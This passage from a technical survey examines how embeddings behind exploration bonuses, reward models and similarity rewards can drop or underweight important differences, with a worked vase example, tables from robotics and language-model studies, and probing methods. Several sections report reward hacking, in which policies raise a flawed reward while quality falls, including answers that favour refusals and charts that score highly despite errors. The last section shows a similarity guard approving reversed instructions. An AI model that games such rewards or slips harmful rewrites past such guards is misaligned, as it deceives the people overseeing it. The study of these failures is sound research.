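Their explanation doesn't quite fit RIDE's formula either. They argue that the next embedding became easy to predict, so the prediction error gave the agent little motivation. That would be true of the curiosity reward, but RIDE rewards the distance between consecutive embeddings, so it should keep rewarding the agent for moving the gripper, however predictable the movement is. Another appendix suggests that this may have been the problem, because the agent could get enough of the bonus without touching the block.

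The penalty areas offer a further explanation. An agent that had no bonus, but had first been taught to push the block, soon stopped pushing after the penalties were introduced. It already knew how to move the block, so a failure to discover pushing does not explain its inaction.

Still, the proposed mechanism is credible, since probes showed that other inverse-dynamics encoders had lost the fruit in catcher and the ball in Pong. Such a loss could affect the bonus twice in this version of RIDE, because the researchers also computed the visit count from the embedding. If φ dropped the block, a state in which only the block had moved would count as a repeat visit. The researchers also suspect that image encoders retain more information by default, which may help explain why curiosity worked in Burda and colleagues' version of Breakout.

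RIDE's success in mazes fits the same explanation. In one set of mazes, it gave an average reward of 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning, while the curiosity reward was between 0.005 and 0.006 for all three. Opening a door is one of the agent's actions, and whether the door is open helps identify that action, so training encourages the encoder to record doors. Part of the difference between RIDE's rewards may come from the visit count, or from the view of the next room through an open door.

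A large bonus for opening doors is useful in a maze, but the formula would give the same bonus for breaking something if that changed the embedding as much. Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggest distinguishing desirable from undesirable impact as future work.

### Changing only the encoder

A cleaner test keeps the bonus the same and changes only φ. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, did this with a bonus for states whose embeddings differ from those seen earlier in the episode:

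b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The sum is over the earlier states, and λ is a small positive number that ensures C has an inverse. The bonus is high when φ(s) points in a direction that few earlier vectors shared. If every state had its own coordinate, b(s) would be about one divided by the number of earlier visits to s, so the formula extends visit counts to states that never repeat exactly.

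Henaff and colleagues normally train φ with inverse dynamics. They also tried a random, fixed network and an encoder that shared its weights with the agent's policy. Both did significantly worse than inverse dynamics on 16 tasks from MiniHack, which is based on a dungeon-exploration game. Random features had almost matched inverse dynamics in Atari, so a comparison in one environment may not carry over to another.

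The task set-up may have favoured inverse dynamics. On some tasks, no method made progress when every action was available, so the researchers allowed only the actions needed to solve them. Features that identify those actions are more likely to be relevant to the task.

The same study shows that a φ chosen by people can also have blind spots. Henaff and colleagues tested NovelD, which gives a bonus only on the first visit to a state in each episode, and varied which part of the observation determined whether a state was new. Using the agent's position worked very well on the nine navigation tasks but failed on all seven tasks that required other skills, such as using magical objects. Using the game's text messages worked very well on the skill tasks but poorly on navigation. Using the whole observation also worked poorly because it included a clock, so no state ever repeated.

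The elliptical bonus with inverse-dynamics features did well on both groups without such choices. But success at navigation is weak evidence that an embedding records anything except position. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that this bonus approximates a count of visited positions on simple navigation tasks. It also notes that the elliptical bonus and NovelD both score the current observation, although what matters may depend on the agent's history.

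Unlike a simple distance, the elliptical bonus can recover a variable that φ has shrunk, though no choice of λ can recover one that φ has dropped completely. Suppose φ(p, v) = (p, 0.01v) and the vase was intact in every earlier state. Breaking it adds 0.01²/λ to the bonus, which is 0.001 if λ = 0.1 and 1 if λ = 0.0001. A small λ also magnifies noise in the encoder, at least until the agent has seen enough of that noise for C to account for it.

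### Using a general-purpose encoder

Designers can use an existing encoder instead of training one on the agent's experience. In *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models*, Andres and Del Ser (2024) tested a method that replaces RIDE's learned embedding with that of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and left the rest of the bonus unchanged.

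They computed the bonus from either the agent's partial view or the full maze, while the policy always received the partial view. The table gives the millions of steps each method needed to learn the best policy. A dash means the method did not learn within the training budget, which ranged from 10 to 50 million steps.

| Environment | RIDE, partial | CLIP, partial | RIDE, full | CLIP, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
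| MultiRoom-N7-S4 | 1.53 | 4.03 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| MultiRoom-N7-S8 | – | – | – | 2.80 |
| MultiRoom-N12-S10 | – | – | – | 4.06 |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 6.82 | 5.29 | 2.07 | 5.13 |
| KeyCorridorS4R3 | – | 17.06 | 7.92 | 8.15 |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlh | 39.03 | 19.92 | 29.02 | 16.53 |

CLIP was the only encoder that worked in the two largest multi-room mazes, and only when the observation showed the full maze. In those mazes, information missing from the observation mattered as much as the choice of encoder. In KeyCorridorS3R3, CLIP took 5.13 million steps with the full view, compared with 2.07 million for RIDE, but it was somewhat faster than RIDE with the partial view.

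Andres and Del Ser suggest that the key corridors contain a greater variety of objects, which helps RIDE learn a good embedding, while CLIP's fixed embedding can't adapt to them. That could explain the result for the full maze, but not why the order reversed with the partial view.

The comparison also changes the input along with the encoder. RIDE received a compact grid listing each cell's object type, colour and condition, while CLIP received a picture of the same scene. A closed door therefore has its own code in RIDE's input, whereas CLIP has to recognise it from pixels. A fixed encoder also gives the agent a stable reward from the start, while RIDE learns its embedding as the agent explores.

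CLIP seemed to depend less on the visit count in the largest mazes. Without the count, CLIP learned MultiRoom-N7-S8 in 11.89 million steps and MultiRoom-N12-S10 in 25.32 million, while RIDE still failed in both. The count always used the agent's partial, coded view, so the CLIP version normally combined two descriptions of the state. If the CLIP embedding did not capture a small change, the resulting state could still be counted as new, but the count could not create a bonus when the distance between the embeddings was zero.

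### Predicting futures and comparing answers

More recent work has looked for embeddings that reflect how states follow one another. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, ask directly which representations should drive exploration. They train two encoders contrastively, much as Myers and colleagues did, one for the present state and action and one for later states. The bonus is the distance between the present situation and a later state from the same run:

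r = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_later)‖

In two mazes and a task with a robot arm, agents with this bonus visited more distinct positions than agents with the curiosity reward or two other established bonuses. A noisy television did not affect the method. The encoders can ignore its images because they are drawn at random at each step and don't help match a situation to its future.

Mohamed and colleagues point out that this bonus rises when the encoders fail to capture a feature they need to match situations to later states. If the encoders omitted a cube's position, for example, the cube's future might look less predictable, and the agent might earn more for going near it. With RIDE, omitting the cube's position would remove the bonus for moving it.

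The comparison with earlier methods changes both the encoder and the bonus, so it cannot show how much the embedding alone contributed. The researchers also measured exploration by counting distinct positions of the agent's body or of the cube, so an agent could ignore everything else in the scene without lowering its score.

Developers now use similar bonuses to encourage language models to try different answers. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) tests several bonuses while training a small model to solve mathematics problems. Two of them use the same embedding, an average of the model's internal vectors over the whole answer. One rewards distance from the nearest earlier answers and averaged 47.4 on five mathematics tests. The other, an elliptical bonus, averaged 48.1. Training for four times as many steps without a bonus averaged 47.3. The 0.7-point difference between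 the two bonuses was therefore nearly as large as the elliptical bonus's 0.8-point advantage over longer training.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a similar average for tasks without a single checkable answer. Averaging can hide a small but important change. If only one token's vector changed in a 1,000-token answer, the average would move by a thousandth of that change. But the vectors for later tokens depend on earlier ones, so leaving out a "not" near the beginning could change the average more than leaving it out at the end.

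## Reward models that score the world through an embedding

A reward model replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it, as an exploration bonus does. If the embedding behind a reward model leaves out the vase, the robot has no other signal that people wanted it intact. Designers either fit a small scoring function, called a reward head, to people's choices, or score each state by its similarity to a goal.

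### Fitting a reward head

To fit a head, designers show people pairs of outcomes and ask which they prefer. The reward is r(s) = g(φ(s)), where g is the head, and the model's prediction for outcomes a and b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Training adjusts the head g to fit its predictions to people's choices. But if φ(a) = φ(b), then r(a) = r(b) for every possible g, and the prediction is always 50%. Suppose 99% of people prefer a crossing that leaves the vase intact to one that breaks it. With φ(p, v) = p, the head predicts 50% however many comparisons it is trained on, and only a change to the encoder can separate the two outcomes.

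People's other choices then look inconsistent. Suppose 90% prefer crossing with the vase intact to standing still, and 90% prefer standing still to crossing and breaking it. The head receives only "right" for either crossing and "left" for standing still. If half the crossings in the data broke the vase, people prefer "right" half the time and appear not to care whether the robot crosses. If one in five broke it, they prefer "right" 74% of the time, and both kinds of crossing score about 1.05 more than standing still. A designer who didn't know about the vase might blame the remaining disagreement on careless annotators.

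The head can also reward a feature that φ keeps but that only correlates with care in the data. Suppose φ records how long the crossing took, and in the data every careful crossing took 12 seconds and every destructive one took 10. A head that rewards slowness fits these choices perfectly, but a robot trained on it can earn the same reward as a careful crossing by waiting two seconds and then walking through the vase.

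Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work out how much such merging costs. Let p be the share of people who prefer one answer to another, p_φ the average of p over all pairs that φ cannot distinguish from this one, and q the model's prediction. With D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the avoidable part of the loss is

E[D(p‖q)] = E[D(p‖p_φ)] + E[D(p_φ‖q)]

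The embedding loss, E[D(p‖p_φ)], comes from differences that φ dropped. The agreement cost, E[D(p_φ‖q)], arises because people's combined choices can form a cycle that no single score can fit, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Dong and colleagues show that a more detailed embedding reduces the embedding loss but can expose more of these cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the sum of the two was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

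With unlimited data and no restriction on g, dropping information from the embedding cannot lower the loss, because a head on the detailed embedding can always copy the scores of a head on the coarser one. The intermediate optimum presumably reflects limited data or how the heads were fitted. The average loss can also be low even if the reward misses rare damage. Giving an intact vase and a broken one the same embedding adds less than 0.0001 bits to the average loss if only one comparison in 10,000 is between the two.

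### Scoring by similarity to a goal

A similarity reward needs no choices from people. The designer supplies a picture or a sentence that describes the goal, an encoder turns it into a vector e, and the reward is often the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way:

r(s) = φ(s)·e / (‖φ(s)‖ ‖e‖)

States with the same embedding again get the same reward. States with nearly the same embedding cause more trouble for a similarity reward than for a trained reward head. Suppose φ(p, v) = (p, 0.01v), where p is the robot's position and v is the state of the vase. The goal is the right side of the room with the vase intact, and the reward is minus the distance to the goal in the embedding. Standing still scores −1, crossing and breaking the vase scores −0.01, and crossing with the vase intact scores 0. If the encoder is precise, a head trained on enough choices can multiply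 the vase coordinate by 100. A similarity reward has no weights to adjust, so a robot that crosses and breaks the vase still gets 99% of the possible improvement over standing still.

The goal can also omit the vase. The sentence "the robot is on the right" is true after both crossings, and a better encoder wouldn't change that.

### When people and robots represent a scene differently

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng et al., 2024) traces many failures in robot learning to a mismatch between the person's embedding and the robot's. A person who watches a robot carry a mug may attend to the mug's angle, the robot's efficiency and the distance from their own belongings. These features make up the person's representation, φ_H, which their choices depend on. The robot interprets those choices through its own representation, φ_R. If φ_R lacks the mug's angle, the robot has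 to explain the choices by other features and may learn the wrong reward.

They measure alignment by how well a linear map F can recover the person's representation from the robot's:

alignment = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R)

The sum runs over states, or sequences of states, and the last term penalises long embeddings because irrelevant features make false correlations more likely. If a person represents the vase room as (p, v), F cannot recover v from the position p alone, but it can recover v exactly from (p, 0.01v) by multiplying the second coordinate by 100. The embedding (p, 0.01v) therefore scores as well as (p, v) on this measure. That score is appropriate for a noiseless embedding with a reward head on top, but not for one that a designer plans to use for similarity.

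Bobu and colleagues recommend asking people about the representation before asking them about the task. To teach the robot a missing feature, a person can give a *feature trace* by guiding it from situations where the feature is strong to ones where it is weak. Each trace provides many comparisons for training a network to compute that feature. If none of the robot's features explain a person's correction, the robot can also treat that as a sign that a feature is missing. In one of the studies they review, features that people taught one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

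People may find it easier to judge similarity than to name a feature. *SIRL* (2023) trains an embedding by asking people which behaviours are alike. In the vase room, a person might group two careful crossings together and set a destructive one apart, and φ would then have to encode the vase. In most cases, embeddings trained this way matched the intended representation better than raw observations or a variational autoencoder did, though they did poorly with too few answers. The questions must also include the relevant cases, because people can't distinguish a run with a broken vase from the others if they never see one.

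### Keeping the reward and changing the encoder

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested several encoders with the same reward formula. A simulated robot arm had to push two objects to a goal area, and a simulated person wanted it to push them together instead of one at a time. The reward matched frames of the robot's video with frames of an expert's video by comparing their embeddings. The robot's policy received the true state directly, so the encoder could affect behaviour only through the reward.

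The researchers trained their own encoder on 150 rankings of three videos each. The table gives the rank correlation between each reward and the true reward, with and without distracting objects on the tabletop.

| Encoder | Two objects | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 150 rankings | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| MVP, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| MVP, trained further on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 |
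| R3M, trained on videos of people with text | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| ImageNet, trained to classify photographs | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Robots trained with the aligned encoder succeeded about 70% of the time, while the others barely exceeded 10%. With only 25 rankings, the aligned encoder's success rate was still about 45%.

Part of this gap arises because the rankings gave information about the person's preferences that the other encoders received only through the expert's videos. But Tian and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an encoder that had learned from ImageNet, so the earlier layers must already have contained much of what the reward needed, and the standard embedding gave it too little weight.

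An ordinary reward model fitted to the same 150 rankings reached correlations of only 0.38 and 0.26, and its embedding depended heavily on the robot's arm and the background. This is consistent with a model that credits correlated features. With 300 rankings, the dependence shifted somewhat towards the objects.

### Wrong charts with near-perfect scores

*Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a model receives a picture of a chart, table or vector graphic and writes code to reproduce it. A program draws an image from the code, and a reward measures how well that image matches the original.

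One common reward is the similarity between the DINO features of the original picture and its reproduction. DINO's training makes these features change little when an image shifts slightly. Such shifts rarely alter what a photograph shows, but they change the data in a chart. One reproduction scored above 0.99 despite errors in the colour bar, the positions of the bubbles and the vertical axis. A table with wrong headings and numbers scored 0.92 on another common reward, TEDS, which compares the structure and text of the code. That high score has a different cause, because TEDS uses neither an image embedding nor the drawn table.

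Liu and colleagues built an alternative by training Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that also reads images, to compare the pictures and list each discrepancy with its type, location and severity. If S is the total severity and S_max the largest total in the batch, code that runs earns

r = 1 + (1 − S / S_max)

They then trained models on each reward with GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The table gives average benchmark scores, where higher is better.

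| Task and starting model | Before | DINO reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Charts, VinciCoder-8B | 67.4 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Tables, Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| Vector graphics, VinciCoder-8B | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.6 |

The DINO reward seriously hurt performance on tables, where success depends on exact text and layout. Training on TEDS also lowered the average on tables, to 74.8, while the reward rose steadily. For vector graphics, DINO training reduced pixel similarity from 81.1 to 76.9 but slightly raised CLIP similarity, from 92.5 to 92.7, so a designer who checked only CLIP would have seen an improvement.

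In chart training, by contrast, the DINO reward rose quickly and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, but their benchmark scores show that the charts improved. GRPO may explain why the reward was still useful when its scores varied so little. It compares answers with one another, so the gap between 0.990 and 0.995 can count as much as the gap between 0.5 and 0.9, provided the better answer gets the higher score.

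The Visual-ERM reward beat the DINO reward in every row, though the two differ in more than their features. Both read images through an encoder, but Visual-ERM was also trained to find errors and can read text. That training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score for identifying discrepancies from 5.3 to 42.1 out of 100, on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better features and how much from better use of them, and a model that scores 42.1 still makes many errors that a policy could exploit.

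Rewards that don't use an embedding can also rise while quality falls. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about images, with a reward rule that checked only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. The reward rose, but a larger model rated the answers almost one point lower than before on a ten-point scale and classed 42.6% of them as reward hacking. That share fell to 25.5% when the rule also checked for keywords from a reference answer.

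### Camera angles and small objects

Robotics researchers often use CLIP to compare a camera image with a written instruction. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plotted CLIP's embeddings of images from five simulated tasks, each viewed from three camera positions. The images clustered by camera position rather than by task. During a correct run, the reward based on CLIP's comparison fluctuated and often fell as the robot approached its goal.

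CLIP's embeddings may still contain information about the task despite the clusters, because the plot reduces high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions, which can hide smaller differences within each cluster. A fixed camera's position affects every frame in much the same way, so it cannot by itself explain a reward that fluctuates during one run.

To remove the camera's influence, Zhou and colleagues retrained the encoder on 500 images from several viewpoints. One network produced a code for the scene, and another produced a code for the viewpoint. A decoder then had to combine the scene code from one image with the viewpoint code from another. After training, the images clustered by task.

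The researchers also strengthened changes in the direction of the goal. If d is the vector from the starting image's embedding to the goal image's, each change x in the embedding becomes

P(x) = α(d·x / ‖d‖²)d + (1 − α)x

When α is close to 1, little remains except movement along d. This can amplify a weak signal, but if φ mapped the start and the goal to the same point, d would be zero and there would be no signal to amplify. In tests, agents without this step usually reached the same final success rate but took longer, while going back to the original encoder consistently lowered performance. The encoder's features evidently mattered more than the final weighting.

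Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, checked whether CLIP could track progress through a task. Their score was

0.7 × similarity to the goal sentence − 0.3 × similarity to the first image

Four frames from each of six successful simulated runs gave 18 steps from one frame to the next. The score rose on 13 of them, while random scores would rise on about nine. The last frame always scored higher than the first, but the score rose at every step in only two runs.

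Large movements, such as a drawer opening, gave clearer signals than inserting a peg or stacking cubes. The peg was about 7 pixels long in CLIP's input, so it could fit entirely inside one of the 32-pixel-wide patches into which CLIP divides an image. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker signals to object size and suggest using smaller patches for such tasks. Their explanation is plausible, but six runs are too few to separate the effect of size from the other differences between tasks.

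They also had a model caption each image and compared the caption with the goal. This got 12 of the 18 steps right. Some captions described the peg as partly inserted when it was lying on the table, and the text encoder gave similar vectors to quite different captions. Another prompt told the captioning model to write "No actions completed" if it was unsure. The model wrote this for every frame, so the text encoder received identical captions and the score rose on none of the steps.

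### Lost by the encoder or misjudged afterwards

The same question arises for models that take a video as input and output a score. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models, including two of their own, on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each model rated, from 1 to 5, how fully the robot had carried out its instruction. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 model trained for robotics, was wrong by 0.906 points on average. It gave a 5 to a robot that left a drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 to a run that ended with a toy monkey hovering above the towel it was supposed to lie on.

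When the researchers asked Gemini to describe these videos, it named the objects correctly. But it described the robot gripping and pulling the handle of the closed drawer, and its description of the successful run ended before the drawer opened. Its visual features may have lacked the drawer's position, so the language layers generated a likely description instead. It is equally possible that the features contained the position but the later layers didn't use it. If the model processed too few frames, the drawer's movement might not have reached the encoder.

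Freezing the encoder and retraining only the layers after it is a better way to tell these explanations apart. Lee and colleagues did this with two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Since most of their videos showed successes, they made artificial failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. The table gives the average error in points.

| Training of the later layers | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
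|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.892 |
| All the data | 0.845 | 0.665 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | – |
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | – |

Each column uses the same vision encoder, so differences within a column must come from how the later layers used the encoder's output. At least part of the original error therefore came from those layers and not from information the encoder had lost. Some of the improvement may come from learning how people use the five-point scale. The remaining error could come from either the encoder or the later layers. Training on data that was almost all successes, with real failures from only one source, made the smaller model worse than no training at all.

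These errors mattered when robots learned from the scores. The table gives success rates over 20 trials for each task.

| Source of the reward | Moving the monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

If retraining the later layers removes an error, the encoder must have kept some information about the relevant difference. If the error remains, the encoder may still have kept that information. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), which scores generated images, training the whole network instead of only the reward head added 9.5, 5.8, 7.6 and 5.3 percentage points on four benchmarks. The frozen features may have lacked relevant information, but a larger trainable network can also make better use of the same features.

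### What text reward models inherit

Developers usually make a text reward model by training a base language model further on people's choices. This training can change the embedding, but the base model still influences the result. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten leading reward models by having them score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the same question. The choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how much their rankings differed from one another.

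A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love" as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found more broadly that Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

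The researchers traced this back to the original language models. If two models give probabilities π₁ and π₂ to an answer y, one can treat the second as a version of the first trained on the reward

r(y) = β log(π₂(y) / π₁(y)) + a constant

where β is a scaling factor. They weighted the log ratio by how likely the models were to use each word, which kept very rare words from dominating. Going from Gemma to Llama, "freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 pairs of models they compared. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference proved surprisingly durable.

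Both kinds of model distinguish love from freedom but weight them differently, so this inheritance is not a blind spot. People's choices in the training data probably provide little evidence about which word is better, so the starting model's preference can persist.

Other faults may also come from how the reward model weights features. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five strong reward models still had biases related to answer length, overconfidence and agreeing with the user, and were also biased towards particular models' writing styles and answers in certain positions. A simple linear change to the model's internal vectors reduced some of these biases, using few labelled examples and without making the reward worse overall. In those cases, the vectors must have kept the unwanted feature separate enough for its influence to be removed. Other biases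 resisted this change, perhaps because the vectors mixed the unwanted feature with useful ones.

None of these studies shows a text reward model giving the same vector to two answers that differ in an important way. Whether this happens could depend on which vector the reward head takes as input. From each of six layers of a frozen language model, *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) combines the vector at the end of the answer with the average over all the answer's tokens. The paper notes that averaging loses local detail, as it can in the exploration bonuses for language models.

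*Probing Preference Representations* trains probes on reward models' embedding vectors to test whether they encode six dimensions of preference. A successful probe shows that the vector contains information about a dimension, but the reward head may still give that information no weight.

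## Testing an embedding against known differences

If people can list the differences that matter, such as a broken vase, a deleted file or a revoked password, they can check an embedding against each one before using it in any measure. They can do this in several ways, and an embedding can pass one check and fail another.

### What a probe can establish

The most common check is a probe, a small model trained to predict a known variable from the frozen embedding. In the catcher experiments, probes revealed that the fruit was missing from the embedding.

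A failed probe is weak evidence that the variable is missing from the embedding. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes did. A linear probe may therefore fail because the embedding encodes the variable nonlinearly.

Stronger probes have the opposite fault: they can detect information that a distance-based measure might not use. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) tested models of molecules after removing information about chemical composition from their embeddings. Probes built from many decision trees still recovered the composition from what remained.

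According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some prefer simple probes, so that a success can be attributed to the embedding rather than the probe. Others prefer the most powerful probe available, because a weak one underestimates how much information the embedding contains. The paper uses decoders of increasing size, plus a control with shuffled targets that shows how much a decoder can fit when the embeddings and targets are unrelated.

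*Excess Separability* (2026) likewise argues that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear probes to name the colour of a particular object in a scene with two objects. Probes on CLIP's text embeddings were right 100% of the time. The researchers also trained control encoders to record which colours were present but not which object had which colour. Probes on these encoders' text embeddings still scored 85%, when guessing would score about 12%. CLIP beat the control, but a score of 85% alone would have been very little evidence that an embedding records which object has which colour.

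### Recoverable but almost weightless

The embedding (p, 0.01v) passes any precise probe, but if the four states are equally common, the vase accounts for only 0.01% of the variance in the vectors. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) recommend also measuring this share, which they call reverse predictivity. It is the fraction of the embedding's variation that a linear model can predict from the variables.

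In a test of DINOv3, a recent version of DINO, on drawn scenes of people and animals, a linear probe on the embedding explained 88% of the variation in the figures' positions, but the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the embedding. The largest DINOv3 model had a higher probe score than the smallest (0.914 versus 0.855), but the positions explained a smaller share of the variation in its embedding (0.169 versus 0.257). Choosing an encoder by its probe score could therefore mean choosing one that gives less weight to the variable being probed.

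A linear probe can score highly even on an untrained network. In a simulation, one recovered two hidden variables almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide. Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest testing whether a probe trained in one visual style works in another. For DINOv3, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 when the style changed.

A drawback of reverse predictivity for auditing side effects is that it depends on how often the variable changes in the data. If only one vase in 1,000 is broken, the vase accounts for just 0.4% of the variance even in the full embedding (p, v).

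Testing the distance itself is more direct. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, did this with LeWorldModel in a simulated two-room building, where a planner chooses actions using the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's embedding. Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLIP's similarity score by checking whether it was higher for a correct caption than for one with the colours swapped. The table lists these tests alongside the probes.

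| Variable | Probe on the embedding | Distance or similarity test |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the two rooms (Singh) | Explains 99.2% of the variation | Correlation with true distance of 0.43, and the embedding distance falls beyond about 120 units |
| Which object has which colour (Koishigarina and colleagues) | 96% correct from images, 100% from text | 56% correct, against 50% for guessing |

Neither fix changed the encoder. With the original distance, Singh's planner reached 26% of goals 100 steps away. Measuring the distance between positions decoded by the probe raised this to 88%. For CLIP, a linear adjustment to the text embeddings helped the model match colours to objects. Singh's evidence comes from one environment and one training run per model, but *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) also finds that LeWorldModel's distances follow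 physical distance only locally.

Lin (2025), in *Perceptual Reality Transformer*, gives a short calculation that shows how cosine similarity can overlook a variable the embedding fully retains. Let u and u′ be unit vectors for two wordings of the same content, with similarity ρ, and let a final coordinate of ε or −ε record a qualification such as "I saw it" or "I imagined it". The original sentence is (u, ε), a faithful paraphrase is (u′, ε), and the opposite claim in the original wording is (u, −ε). Cosine similarity prefers the opposite claim whenever

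2ε² < 1 − ρ

With ρ = 0.9, that means any ε below about 0.22. A probe can recover the sign of the last coordinate perfectly no matter how small ε is.

This mismatch is common but not universal. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, had three language models play 30 characters. Linear probes identified the character with scores of 0.73 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cosine similarity on the same vectors scored 0.56 to 0.77. Keeping only ten directions chosen using the labels raised the cosine scores by 0.10 to 0.14, while keeping the ten with the most variation lowered them slightly. For the sentiment of single sentences, the gap between probe and cosine scores was only 0.03 to 0.09.

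A failed distance test doesn't always matter. In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) compared four world models on a task where a T-shaped block had to be pushed to a goal. In the most successful model, a probe explained 97% of the variation in the block's state, but the distance to the goal tracked the remaining steps poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.33. They suggest that this did little harm because a second network supplied nearby subgoals, so distances had to be right only over short ranges. An impact measure that compares the present with a distant baseline has no subgoals, so it needs distances to be right over long ranges too.

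### Changing one variable at a time

A sensitivity test changes one variable, holds the rest fixed and compares the movement of φ with its movement under a reference change:

sensitivity = ‖φ(s with the change) − φ(s)‖ / ‖φ(s with the reference change) − φ(s)‖

For the embedding (p, 0.01v), breaking the vase has a sensitivity of 0.01 relative to crossing the room. If people think the breakage matters at least as much as where the robot stands, this ratio should be at least 1. A second reference change should be harmless, such as dimmer light, to show whether the breakage stands out from ordinary variation. The 1,000-fold gap between control-relevant and noise inputs in the METRA experiments came from a test of this kind.

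*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example where a harmless rewording moved the vector more than a negation did. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98.

Singh tested whether the embedding's distance reflected the wall between the two rooms by comparing pairs of positions that were equally far apart, some in the same room and some on opposite sides of the wall. An agent has to go through the door to reach the other side, but the squared distance was 4% smaller for pairs separated by the wall.

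An embedding that detects a small change may not detect a larger one. In Singh's model, the average distance between embeddings was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, 20.7 for those 100 to 120 units apart and 19.9 for those more than 150 apart. An audit that moved the agent only a few steps would have missed that embedding distance stops growing at long range. Combinations of changes also need testing, since an encoder that detects a broken vase in daylight may miss it at night.

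### Testing the finished measure with pairs

A measure can ignore a change that the embedding φ captures, and a measure based on learned values can detect a change that φ drops, as when the shards block the robot's way. A paired-change test therefore runs both members of a pair through the whole calculation, including any baseline, value network and alarm threshold. Some pairs differ harmlessly, by a paraphrase or a change of lighting, and others differ in a way that matters, such as a deleted file. The *miss rate* is the share of consequential pairs that trigger no alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless pairs that trigger one.

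Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, ran such a test on a guard from a working agent system. The guard embeds an instruction and a rewritten version, and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. It raised no alarms, either for the 56 rewrites that broke the meaning or for the 15 faithful ones. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96. The harmful rewrites scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99, so moving the threshold would not have helped much.

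The way people write test pairs can distort the result. Reversing an instruction often takes one word, while restating it faithfully in fresh language replaces nearly all of them. In Frias's texts, the overlap in wording with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. With pairs like these, similarity ranked every reversal above every faithful restatement in 13 of 18 tests, which makes the encoders look perfectly backwards. Frias's solution is to vary wording and meaning separately. For the instruction "Keep the old backups", a balanced set might look like this:

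| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Keep the older backups | Don't erase previous copies |
| Opposite meaning | Delete the old backups | Erase previous copies |

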